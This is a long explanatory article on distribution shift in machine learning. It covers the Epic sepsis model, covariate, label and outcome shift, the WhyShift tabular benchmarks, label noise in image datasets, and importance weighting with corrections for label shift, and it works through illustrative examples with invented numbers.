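# Limits of modeling assumptions and of scaling as remedies for distribution shift in machine learning

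## Distribution shift and its two standard remedies

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. A model learns statistical regularities from past cases, such as hospital records from certain years, and applies them to new ones. If the new cases come from another place, period or group of people, some of those regularities may be weaker or absent, and the predictions get worse. Two remedies dominate work on the problem. One is to assume something about how the data will change and build the training method on that assumption. The other is to train larger models on larger and more varied datasets.

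### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals use, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic developed it on data from about 400,000 patients in three health systems between 2013 and 2015 (Liu, Cai and colleagues, *Modeling and Exploiting Data Heterogeneity under Distribution Shifts*, conference tutorial, 2023). Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

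*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The model missed 1,709 of those cases (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

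Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis in the study, the model flagged 183 (7%) who had not received timely antibiotics. The tutorial's slides misreport this as a failure to identify 93% of the patients whose antibiotics came late, but the 2,552 also includes patients who were treated promptly.

It is not clear how much of the drop comes from distribution shift, even though the example is widely used. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, attributed the discrepancy to definitions. Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US public health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong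 under its own definition. Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That choice does not affect the AUC, which covers every threshold, and a low threshold should have made missed cases rarer.

Still, the model's performance varied from hospital to hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs in external validations ranging from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

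Inputs can also change over time. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that the daily share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21% across the 24 hospitals within weeks of COVID-19's arrival. Michigan paused the alerts. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left sicker patients in the beds. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the rise is evidence that the inputs had changed, but not necessarily that the model was making more mistakes.

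The second version of Epic's sepsis model, from 2022, lets each hospital system adjust the model on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) measured AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases still ranged from 14 to 37 across the systems, and at those thresholds at least 74% of flagged hospital stays were false alarms. Epic also changed the type of model and addressed earlier methodological problems, and all four systems used the local adjustment, so these results don't show how much the local data contributed.

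### Source, target and the kinds of shift

X denotes a model's inputs, such as age, pulse and laboratory results, and Y denotes the outcome it predicts, such as whether the patient develops sepsis. The training data come from the source distribution P of pairs (X, Y), and people use the model on data from the target distribution Q. For the first Epic model, P describes patients in three health systems from 2013 to 2015, and one of the many target distributions Q describes Michigan's patients in 2018 and 2019.

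Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). Given n source cases and a loss ℓ that measures how bad each prediction is, ERM picks the model f that minimizes the average

(1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

For example, suppose we fit a sepsis score to minimize its average error over past patients. These patients all come from the source distribution P, so a low average error is evidence about the score's performance on P but not direct evidence about its performance on the target distribution Q.

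A joint distribution factors as P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X), where P(X) is how often each input occurs and P(Y | X) is how likely each outcome is given the input. In covariate shift, or X-shift, only P(X) changes. For example, a hospital may begin to admit older patients while the risk for a patient of a given age with given readings stays the same. In outcome shift, or Y|X-shift, P(Y | X) changes, so the same inputs go with different outcomes. Namkoong's lecture *Week 2* (2025) gives the example of an average one-bedroom apartment, which rents for $3,075 in Manhattan and $1,050 in Pittsburgh. A model trained in one city on the apartment's features alone will mispredict rents in the other.

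Label shift splits the distribution the other way, as P(Y) · P(X | Y). P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. During an epidemic, for example, more people have the disease, but it produces the same symptoms. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends this assumption when the outcome causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms. Label shift usually changes P(Y | X) too, since a cough is stronger evidence of flu when flu is common. But if the input fully determines the outcome, covariate shift and label shift can both hold.

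In-distribution (ID) accuracy is a model's accuracy on fresh source data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is its accuracy on target data. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* compares the two for a sepsis model trained by ERM on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 admissions, about 11 of them with sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms in the later period than its performance on the earlier period would predict. Its OOD accuracy was therefore about eight percentage points lower than its ID accuracy.

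### Why every remedy needs an assumption

No training method works under every possible shift. Suppose the outcome is either 0 or 1, and two possible targets, Q₁ and Q₂, contain the same inputs with opposite outcomes. However much labelled source data and unlabelled target data a researcher has, the evidence is the same in both cases, so the researcher ends up with the same model f. Wherever f is right under Q₁, it is wrong under Q₂, and vice versa. Its two error rates therefore sum to 1, so at least one of them is one half or more, which is no better than tossing a coin.

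The difficulty also arises in settings more ordinary than the example of opposite labels. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) asked when a researcher with complete knowledge of the source distribution and of the target inputs can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target. They proved that this is possible only if some assumption about the shift narrows the possible Q(Y | X) down to one. Without such an assumption, measuring the accuracy is as hard as finding the best predictor.

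In their example, the researcher even knows that the shift is either a covariate shift or a label shift, but not which. The example uses two overlapping bell curves, but a yes-or-no medical test with invented numbers makes the same point with simple arithmetic. In the source, half the people are ill, and the test is positive for 90% of the ill and 30% of the well. In the target, 36% of people test positive, which is exactly consistent with either assumption.

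| Per 100 people | Source | Target under covariate shift | Target under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and ill | 45 | 27 | 9 |
| Positive and well | 15 | 9 | 27 |
| Negative and ill | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Negative and well | 35 | 56 | 63 |
| Errors if we call every positive ill | 20 | 17 | 28 |
| Errors if we call everyone well | 50 | 35 | 10 |

Under covariate shift, a positive test still means a 75% chance of illness, so it makes sense to keep trusting the test. Under label shift, the illness has become rare and a positive test means only a 25% chance, so calling everyone well makes fewer mistakes than trusting the test. A modest number of diagnoses from the target would help distinguish the two kinds of shift, but more source cases or more test results without diagnoses would not.

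A wrong choice can make performance worse. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied reweighting, which gives more weight in training to the source cases that most resemble the target. They found pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, but reweighting significantly improves performance on one and dramatically worsens it on the other.

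Even a true assumption may not guarantee low error on the target distribution. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reviews theorems in which a training method can have a target error above one half, even though covariate shift holds and the source and target inputs are close by the theory's own measure of distance. Covariate shift constrains outcomes only for inputs that occur in both distributions, and a target may consist largely of inputs that the source lacks. Garg and colleagues therefore add the condition that every input in the target also occurs in the source.

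These results show what could happen, but not how often real shifts are this harmful. Garg and colleagues' own work gives some reason for optimism. Their method predicts target accuracy from the model's confidence on unlabelled target cases, and its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, over shifts that ranged from corrupted images to new subpopulations. Their own theorem implies that the method must fail on some shifts. Its success on so many suggests that the shifts in common benchmarks share a good deal of structure, which a method can rely on even if nobody has stated it explicitly.

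Every method relies on some assumption about how the training data relate to the target. A hospital that uses an ERM model on new patients assumes that they resemble the patients in the training data closely enough. A company that trains on data from the whole internet assumes that the target resembles some part of that data, or that what the model learned from it carries over. Choosing between modeling assumptions and scaling is therefore partly a choice between stated and unstated assumptions.

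### The two remedies compared

Research on distribution shift is older than modern machine learning; statisticians, economists and control theorists all worked on versions of it. In machine learning, researchers studied particular kinds of shift in the 2000s, and a wave of new algorithms followed in the 2010s. In their 2023 tutorial Liu and colleagues, who work at Tsinghua and Columbia universities, sorted the existing answers into two approaches, "make modeling assumptions" and "scale up data and models". Hongseok Namkoong, one of the four, used the same comparison in his 2025 lecture. It comes to this:

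| Remedy | Strength | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Make modeling assumptions | The assumptions about the shift are clear | Current methods do not give consistent robustness on many real shifts |
| Scale up data and models | It improves robustness on many real shifts | Data relevant to a particular application can be costly |

A modeling assumption here is a stated restriction on how the target may differ from the source. The researcher may assume that only the inputs change, that the target lies within some distance of the training data, or that some relationship between inputs and outcome is the same everywhere. Each assumption leads to its own training method and makes explicit what must be true for that method to work. According to the tutorial, people who use these methods seldom check whether the assumptions hold. Liu and colleagues compared several of the methods with ERM and found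 no significant improvement. Similarly, in the intensive-care study, a method that also used 1,500 unlabelled records from 2017 to 2019 missed about as many sepsis cases as ERM trained on the same labelled data alone.

The case for scale rests mainly on models that learn from text and images on the internet, especially CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on some 400 million captioned pictures. Such data are cheap because nobody has to label them. But for medical records, driving data and experimental results, each case can require money, months of work, or a patient's time. Liu and colleagues argue that even where data are plentiful, more data of the wrong kind does not make up for a missing group or relationship.

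The table lists only cost as a limitation of scale, but a larger budget would not necessarily solve the problem, because the argument from opposite labels applies to a model of any size. More source data, however varied, help with a given target only if they carry information about how inputs and outcomes are related there. Data from a thousand more hospitals might have supplied that information for Michigan's sepsis patients, but might not have if Michigan's doctors ordered tests and antibiotics in their own way. A few thousand of Michigan's own records would have been a safer choice.

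Liu and colleagues instead recommend studying the application first, then choosing the assumptions, or the data to collect, based on what has changed. This advice rests on two empirical claims that could be wrong or become outdated as models grow. The claim against assumptions would be wrong if methods whose assumptions match the shift consistently beat ERM on real data. The claim about scale would need revising if the gains shrank on shifts unlike those between collections of photographs, or if general-purpose data could replace the costly kind. Much also depends on which shifts occur in practice. When only the inputs change, a single model can in principle serve both source and target, but it often cannot when the same inputs require different predictions. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the serious losses in tabular data about people to this second kind of shift, called outcome shift.

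## Changes in the inputs and changes in what they imply

Outcome shift can occur even when the process that produces outcomes stays the same. This happens when the data omit a factor that affects the outcome and is more common in one place than in another. Researchers give this as the main reason outcome shift is frequent in tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as census or patient records).

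### How a missing variable creates outcome shift

Let C be a variable that affects the outcome but that nobody recorded, and suppose it is either 0 or 1. The probability of Y given the recorded inputs X is then an average over the two values of C:

P(Y | X) = P(Y | X, C=1) · P(C=1 | X) + P(Y | X, C=0) · P(C=0 | X).

Suppose Y depends on X and C in the same way in the source and the target. If C=1 is more common in the target among cases with the same X, the weights in the average change, and so does P(Y | X). The weights can change even if C=1 is equally common overall, as long as it now occurs with different inputs. *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* (2024) uses this average to explain why classifiers fail in new settings.

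In an example with invented numbers, all workers have identical census records. Y=1 means a worker earns more than $50,000, and C=1 means the worker lives near a large city's job market. The probability of Y=1 is 0.7 if C=1 and 0.3 if C=0. In the source, C=1 for 90% of the workers, so 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of them earn more than $50,000. The best rule predicts Y=1 for everyone and is wrong for 34%. In the target, C=1 for 10% of the workers, so 34% earn more than $50,000 and the same rule is wrong for 66%. Predicting Y=0 for everyone in the target would be wrong for 34%.

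More source data would not help, because it would only make the estimate of the 66% more precise, and that figure is already correct for the source. A larger model would not help either, since the records are identical. Nor would unlabelled records from the target, which would look the same as those from the source. As with opposite labels, any rule that ignores C is wrong for at least half of the workers in one of the two places. If the census recorded C, the rule "predict 1 when C=1" would be wrong for 30% of workers in both places.

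Relative regret measures how much a source-trained model loses in this way. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, define it as

E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_P(X))] / min_f E_Q[ℓ(Y, f(X))] − 1.

E_Q is the average over the target, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The minimum runs over all models f of a given class, such as all decision trees of a certain size, and f_P is the model of that class with the lowest error on the source. In the example, relative regret is 0.66 / 0.34 − 1, or 94%. Here is how it depends on the frequency of C in the target:

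| Target workers with C=1 | Error of the source rule | Lowest error without C | Relative regret | Error with C recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, as in the source | 34% | 34% | 0% | 30% |
| 60% | 46% | 46% | 0% | 30% |
| 10% | 66% | 34% | 94% | 30% |

In the middle row, outcome shift lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points, but the relative regret is zero because predicting Y=1 is still the best rule. Retraining on target data would not improve accuracy, but recording C would. Relative regret therefore measures how much a better model of the same class could improve on the current one, which may be quite different from the drop in accuracy. Because it is a ratio, an increase in error from 2% to 4% gives a relative regret of 100% if 2% was still achievable.

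Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, produced the effect in real data by leaving education out of the inputs to a model trained on West Virginia census records to predict whether a person had a job. The model was right for 70% of people in West Virginia but only 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. When they added education and retrained the model, still only on West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. They knew which variable was missing because they had removed it themselves, but an analyst who saw the same drop in practice would have to guess.

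Recording C solves the problem only if Y depends on X and C in the same way everywhere. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which it does. Doctors give a treatment more often to severely ill patients, who are also less likely to recover, and the data omit severity. If severe illness becomes more common, the association between treatment and recovery can change even though the treatment works as well as before for patients of a given severity. Recording severity would correct for this change, but not for a change in the treatment's effect itself, which can happen when patients develop resistance to a drug. While severity is missing, as Barboza and colleagues point out, observational data alone cannot establish that the treatment's effect has stayed the same.

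The missing variable may affect the inputs as well as the outcome. *When Shift Happens* (2025) shows that a change in one unobserved variable can cause covariate shift, label shift and outcome shift at once. For instance, if a region loses its largest employer, its population may become older, fewer people may earn a high income, and the same qualifications may lead to lower pay. So the useful question about a real shift is usually how much of the performance loss each kind accounts for.

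### How common outcome shift is in tabular data

The tutorial's claim that outcome shift causes most serious losses in tabular data rests on WhyShift, a testbed that Liu and colleagues built from five datasets. Three come from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and are used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a young adult has moved house within a year, and whether someone on a low income has public health insurance. The other two are used to predict how severe a traffic accident is and whether a taxi ride takes more than 30 minutes. The source and target are usually different US states or, for taxis, different cities. In a few pairs, they are different years in the same state.

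The researchers highlighted seven of their 22 settings, and these seven contain 169 source-target pairs. They trained XGBoost, a popular method that combines many small decision trees, on each source and measured how much accuracy it lost on the target. They divided this loss between covariate shift and outcome shift by comparing the model's errors on inputs that the source and target have in common. Among the pairs where accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points, outcome shift explained over half of the loss in 87.2% of pairs and over 60% of it in 70.2%.

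The paper is inconsistent about these figures. Its main text describes all 169 pairs as losing more than eight points, but the appendix gives 169 as the number of pairs before that cut. The paper does not report how many remain after it. The number may be as low as 47, the smallest that fits both percentages (41 and 33 pairs out of 47). The introduction also gives 80% where the later text gives 87.2%.

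In one of the pairs, a model trained to predict incomes in California was tested in Puerto Rico. Its accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points, and outcome shift accounted for 89% of the drop. The mix of sexes and races in the two datasets was similar, but 59% of the Californians earned $50,000 or less, compared with 89% of the Puerto Ricans. People with similar records often earned less in Puerto Rico.

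For all 22 settings, Liu and colleagues also list how many pairs lost more than five points and which kind of shift explained most of the loss. Adding up their counts by task gives a more mixed picture:

| Task and type of shift | Recorded inputs | Pairs with most of the loss from outcome shift |
|---|---|---|
| Income, between states | 9 | 67 of 69 |
| Public health insurance, between states | 18 | 104 of 115 |
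| Moving house, between states | 21 | 84 of 99 |
| Taxi rides, between cities | 7 | 4 of 5 |
| Accident severity, between states | 47 | 12 of 25 |
| Public health insurance, between years | 18 | 0 of 4 |

The accident row excludes the pairs with California as the source, because the paper lists 31 of them but there were only 13 targets. Among the remaining pairs, outcome shift explained most of the loss in all seven with Texas as the source, but in only five of the 18 with Florida or Minnesota as the source.

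The finding is thus mainly about US census data and differences between states. In the four pairs that compare years, covariate shift explained most of the loss. Four pairs is a very small sample, but the result matters for a model like Epic's, which hospitals use for years after its training data end. The table also fits the missing-variable explanation fairly well, because in the comparisons between states, outcome shift is less dominant when the data record more inputs. But the tasks differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

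The August 2025 version of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the same team's successor to that paper, covers eight datasets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 model configurations. Outcome shift was still the most common kind, and methods designed for robustness, including DRO, did no better than ordinary ones. The enlarged testbed has three more datasets but only three more pairs, so it broadens the evidence less than the number of datasets suggests.

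The researchers chose the sources in WhyShift, which might have affected the result. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* by using all 7,650 pairs of states across the three census tasks. They too found mainly outcome shift. However, their plots show only the 500 pairs in each task with the largest loss from outcome shift, and outcome shift would look important in those regardless of the other pairs. The pairs are also far from independent, because they all come from the same 51 places in one country. Neither testbed has medical data, so the results may not carry over to hospitals.

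The share of a loss attributed to outcome shift also depends on the attribution method. These studies used XGBoost as the reference model, and a model that makes different mistakes could give different shares. Researchers can compare outcomes only for inputs that occur in both distributions, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that outcome shift is not well defined for other inputs. For example, if nobody in the source has a certain occupation, there are no source incomes to compare with the target's. The method used for WhyShift counts losses on such inputs as covariate shift, even if their outcomes would also have differed, so it may understate outcome shift.

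However, some of the outcome shift in WhyShift may be label shift, which usually changes P(Y | X) as well. The large gap between California and Puerto Rico in the share of high earners is consistent with this. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) found that accuracy losses correlated closely with changes in outcome frequencies across 15 tasks. The distinction matters in practice because a researcher who can assume label shift needs to learn far less about the target than one who must learn a new relationship between X and Y.

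### Why older tabular benchmarks looked milder

Results on earlier tabular benchmarks were more reassuring, largely because researchers built those benchmarks to study fairness between demographic groups. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows on Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) trained more than 340,000 model configurations on eight datasets and found that ordinary tree-based methods performed well across subgroups, even compared with methods designed for fairness or robustness.

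Liu and colleagues calculated the relative regret on five datasets of this kind. They trained XGBoost on the largest demographic group and tested it on the smallest, for example training on white men and testing on non-white women. The relative regret was small in all five, so a model trained on one group did nearly as well on the other as any model of the same class could.

A likely reason is that the groups come from the same survey. People in the same state and year share an economy, a labour market and a set of laws, whatever their sex or race. Census records leave out these factors, which vary from state to state. When the source and target share them, the missing variables have similar distributions in both, so the two differ mostly in their inputs.

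A shift that Liu and colleagues constructed supports this explanation. They used only Californian incomes, with mostly younger people in the source and mostly older people in the target. The model lost 11 points of accuracy, and the method attributed none of that loss to outcome shift, so covariate shift is not always mild.

The small relative regret on the older benchmarks suggests that a single model could serve both groups nearly as well as two separate ones. Success on such a benchmark is therefore little evidence about how a method would perform in states or hospitals that need different predictions for the same inputs. P(Y | X) may still have differed between groups, because the probabilities can change a good deal while the best prediction stays the same, as the middle row of the first table shows.

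### Whether images are different

Many researchers think outcome shift is rarer in images. Liu and colleagues argue that pixels usually contain most of the information needed to predict the label. Zeng and colleagues add that good human labels are consistent from one image to another.

The formula for P(Y | X) supports the first argument, because how common C is hardly affects the result when the inputs nearly determine C. Suppose the workers' records in the earlier example included an indicator of C that is right 99% of the time. Among workers whose indicator is 1, the share earning more than $50,000 would be 70% in the source and 67% in the target, compared with 66% and 34% without the indicator. The best prediction would be the same in both places.

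Some direct evidence also comes from Cai and colleagues, who applied their attribution method to a model that classifies land use from satellite images. The training images were taken before 2013, and the target images came from 2016 or later and a different mix of regions. For the model trained by ERM, changes in the inputs accounted for most of the loss in performance. The researchers compared the features the network extracted rather than the pixels, so the result depends partly on the network.

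Liu and colleagues make an exception for severe label noise, meaning many wrong labels. Label noise causes outcome shift when the error rate differs between the source and the target. If annotators mislabel the same 5% of images in both, P(Y | X) does not change between them.

ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories long used to test image models, is an example. Its ordinary test images have a moderate rate of label errors. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports new labels for 625 of the categories and finds that about 5% of the images have no correct ImageNet label. The rate of label errors is much higher in ImageNet-Hard, a set of 10,980 difficult images, half of them from ImageNet. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% of its labels are wrong. In an earlier relabelling, human raters had accepted none of the proposed categories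 for 39% of the images that the study traced back to ImageNet, compared with 6% of ImageNet's test images as a whole.

When people collect images that models get wrong, they also collect images with wrong labels. The same kind of picture is therefore more likely to have a wrong label in ImageNet-Hard, which is a kind of outcome shift for a model tested on it. Some of the model's apparent errors are correct answers. According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), ImageNet's labelling errors also carry over into the test sets that researchers derived from it.

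Images with more than one correct label cause a related problem. Researchers built ImageNet-V2 as a new test set by repeating ImageNet's procedure, and models score lower on it than on the original. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes the drop to images with several valid labels. If such images are more common in the new set, the change is a covariate shift, but much of the drop comes from marking valid answers wrong.

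A more serious objection to the claim about images is that labelling conventions differ from place to place. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, trained models on four large public collections totalling more than 200,000 chest X-rays, and tested each model on the other collections. Models transferred well for some findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, but worst for "infiltration", a vague term for a shadow on the lung.

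The researchers concluded that the labels differed more than the images did. They argued that if only the images had changed, it would be surprising for over half of the findings to transfer well while the rest varied widely. This argument is not conclusive, because a change of X-ray machine could also affect some findings more than others. The relabelling results are stronger evidence because the images are identical. When other teams relabelled images from the US National Institutes of Health collection, their pneumonia labels agreed with the original ones at an F1 score of only 10%. The F1 score combines the share of positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives found, and 100% means perfect agreement.

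A labelling convention can act as the missing variable C. *Deep EM with Hierarchical Latent Label Modelling for Multi-Site Prostate Lesion Segmentation* (2026) treats the labels on prostate scans as noisy versions of the truth and estimates a separate error rate for each hospital. For example, if one hospital's readers mark 90% of the truly diseased tissue and another's mark 60%, the same scan will tend to be labelled differently, even though the disease looks the same in both places. A model can't correct for this from the pixels alone, because they contain no information about who will read the scan. So the claim about images is plausible for everyday objects, whose names most people agree on, but much weaker for images that need expert judgment.

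Such differences also affect the advice to use local data. Cohen and colleagues advise against adapting a model to a hospital's own labels, because the model may learn the local readers' habits rather than the disease. Whether they are right depends on what the labels record. Local records of events such as deaths or job losses show what the model should predict, but local records of opinions may only teach it to agree with the staff.

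The first Epic sepsis model may have had this kind of problem. If Singh is right that the discrepancy came from differing definitions of sepsis, much of the apparent drop in performance was an outcome shift, and data from more hospitals that use Epic's billing definition would not have removed it.

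## Assuming that only the inputs or only the labels change

If we assume covariate shift or label shift, unlabelled data from the target can be enough to correct a model trained on the source, as long as the source covers the cases that occur in the target. Correcting for an unrestricted change requires labelled data from the target.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting trains a model on source cases but counts each case according to how much more common its inputs are in the target. Let p(x) and q(x) be the frequency of input x in the source and in the target, and let L(x) be a model's average loss on cases with that input. The model's average loss on the target is then

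Σₓ q(x) · L(x) = Σₓ p(x) · [q(x) / p(x)] · L(x).

The right-hand side is an average over the source, with each case weighted by q(x)/p(x). The calculation is valid only if L(x) is the same in both distributions, which follows from covariate shift, and p(x) is above zero wherever q(x) is. Statisticians have used such weights since at least the 1950s to study populations they could not sample directly. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proposed them for fitting models under covariate shift.

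Suppose that 80% of people in the source are young, but only 20% in the target. Each young person gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each old person a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. A hospital has to choose between two diagnostic rules, with invented error rates:

| | Error among the young | Error among the old | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 10% | 30% | 14% | 26% |
| Rule B | 25% | 15% | 23% | 17% |

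ERM chooses rule A because rule A makes fewer errors on the source data. With the weights, rule A's error on the source data becomes 0.8 × 0.25 × 10% + 0.2 × 4 × 30% = 26%, which is its target error. Weighted training therefore chooses rule B, which has the lower target error.

The disadvantage is a loss of precision. In 1,000 source records, the 200 old people now have 80% of the total weight. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which here is 1,000² / (800 × 0.25² + 200 × 4²), or about 308. The weighted sample is thus worth about 31% of the original. It shrinks quickly as old people become rarer in the source, even though the target stays the same:

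| Old people per 1,000 source records | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 308 |
| 100 | 8 | 155 |
| 50 | 16 | 78 |
| 10 | 80 | 16 |
| 1 | 800 | 1.6 |
| 0 | undefined | none |

If the source has no old people, the weighted average covers only the young and puts rule A's error at 10%. A researcher who compares the inputs will notice that old people are missing, but no choice of weights can correct for this.

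Poor overlap is a bigger problem when there are many inputs. If ten independent traits each fall from 80% to 20% prevalence, each shift cuts the effective sample to 31% of its previous size, so a million records end up as informative as about eight. Real inputs are correlated, so the loss is usually smaller than this, but patient records can easily contain more than ten measurements.

The weights must also be estimated, since p(x) and q(x) are usually unknown. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007), in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, call it naive to estimate p(x) and q(x) separately and then divide, and instead estimate the ratio directly. Dividing is risky because a small error in p(x) has a large effect on the ratio where p(x) is small. One simple direct method is to train a classifier to tell target records from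 source records. Given equal numbers of both, a record's weight is the odds that it comes from the target. An old person's record comes from the target with probability 0.8, so its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

### Why weighting has little effect on many large networks

Weights matter when no available model does well on every input. Rules A and B each do badly on one age group, so the choice between them depends on how common each group is. A more flexible model could apply rule A to the young and rule B to the old, which would be best for any mix of ages. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives the general argument, which goes back to Shimodaira. The true P(Y | X) has the lowest expected loss at every input, so it also has the lowest average loss over any distribution of inputs. If the model class contains it, unweighted training will find it given enough data, and weighting mostly adds noise.

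Large neural networks avoid compromise in another way, because they can classify every training case correctly. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell photographs of cats from those of dogs. The weights on the training images ranged from counting each dog 256 times as much as each cat to the reverse. Early in training, the weights clearly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had largely disappeared. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of the networks that differed only in their random starting values. The 82% somewhat overstates the agreement, because each of the 17 models was a majority vote of nine networks, which evens out random differences.

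The cause is the shape of the usual loss function, cross-entropy. Let m be a case's margin, which measures how far the case lies on the correct side of the model's decision boundary. Once m is large, the loss on the case is roughly e^(−m), so giving the case a weight of 256 raises its loss as much as reducing its margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. This matters while margins are small, but a network that already classifies everything correctly can keep lowering its loss by increasing all the margins, and a difference of 5.5 eventually becomes negligible. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) shows that, for linear models that can separate the classes perfectly, training converges to the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest cases, whatever the weights.

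That result is about very long training, and in practice people often stop much earlier. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases. With extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 passes through the training data to settle, while people typically train it for three or four. Weights can therefore still have an effect in ordinary use, but how much depends on when training stops. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated several of the experiments and also found that the effect fades.

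Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters and so keeps the margins from growing indefinitely, restored some of the effect of the importance weights. But the size of that effect depends on the size of the penalty, and the theory of importance weighting gives no guidance on how large the penalty should be. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore the effect. Discarding some cases from one class, instead of giving them less weight, changed the networks' predictions, and Byrd and Lipton suggest this as an alternative when there are plenty of data.

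Another solution is to use a loss that falls like 1/m for large margins m rather than like e^(−m), as Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) do in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* To offset a weight of 256, a case now needs a margin 256 times as large, so the weights still matter after long training. On image datasets, their weighted loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. However, they recommend, based on their theory, weights close to the cube of the usual q/p. If one class is ten times as common as the other in the source and equally common in the target, cases from the rare class should count about 1,000 times as much, not ten times.

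### Correcting for label shift

Under label shift, the correct weight is the ratio of target to training outcome frequencies, q(y)/p(y), but q(y) is unknown when the target data has no labels. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a pneumonia model trained on X-rays of which 0.1% show the disease. In January, the model suddenly flags 5% of patients. The true rate is probably not 5%, since the model misses some cases and raises some false alarms.

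Their solution uses the model's known error rates. If P(X | Y) has not changed, a fixed classifier is right and wrong about sick people as often as before, and the same goes for healthy people. The frequency of each prediction ŷ in the target is therefore

q(ŷ) = Σ_y P(ŷ | y) · q(y).

Labelled source data give P(ŷ | y) through the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier makes each prediction for each true class. Unlabelled target data give q(ŷ). Solving the equations then gives q(y), the only remaining unknown.

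The medical test from the first section is positive for 90% of the ill and 30% of the well, and 36% of people in the target test positive. If the share of ill people is s, then 0.9s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.36, so s is 10%, down from 50% in the source. The weights are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the ill and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the well. They can also correct the predictions without any retraining. In the source a positive test meant a 75% chance of illness, and in the target it means

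(0.75 × 0.2) / (0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1.8) = 25%.

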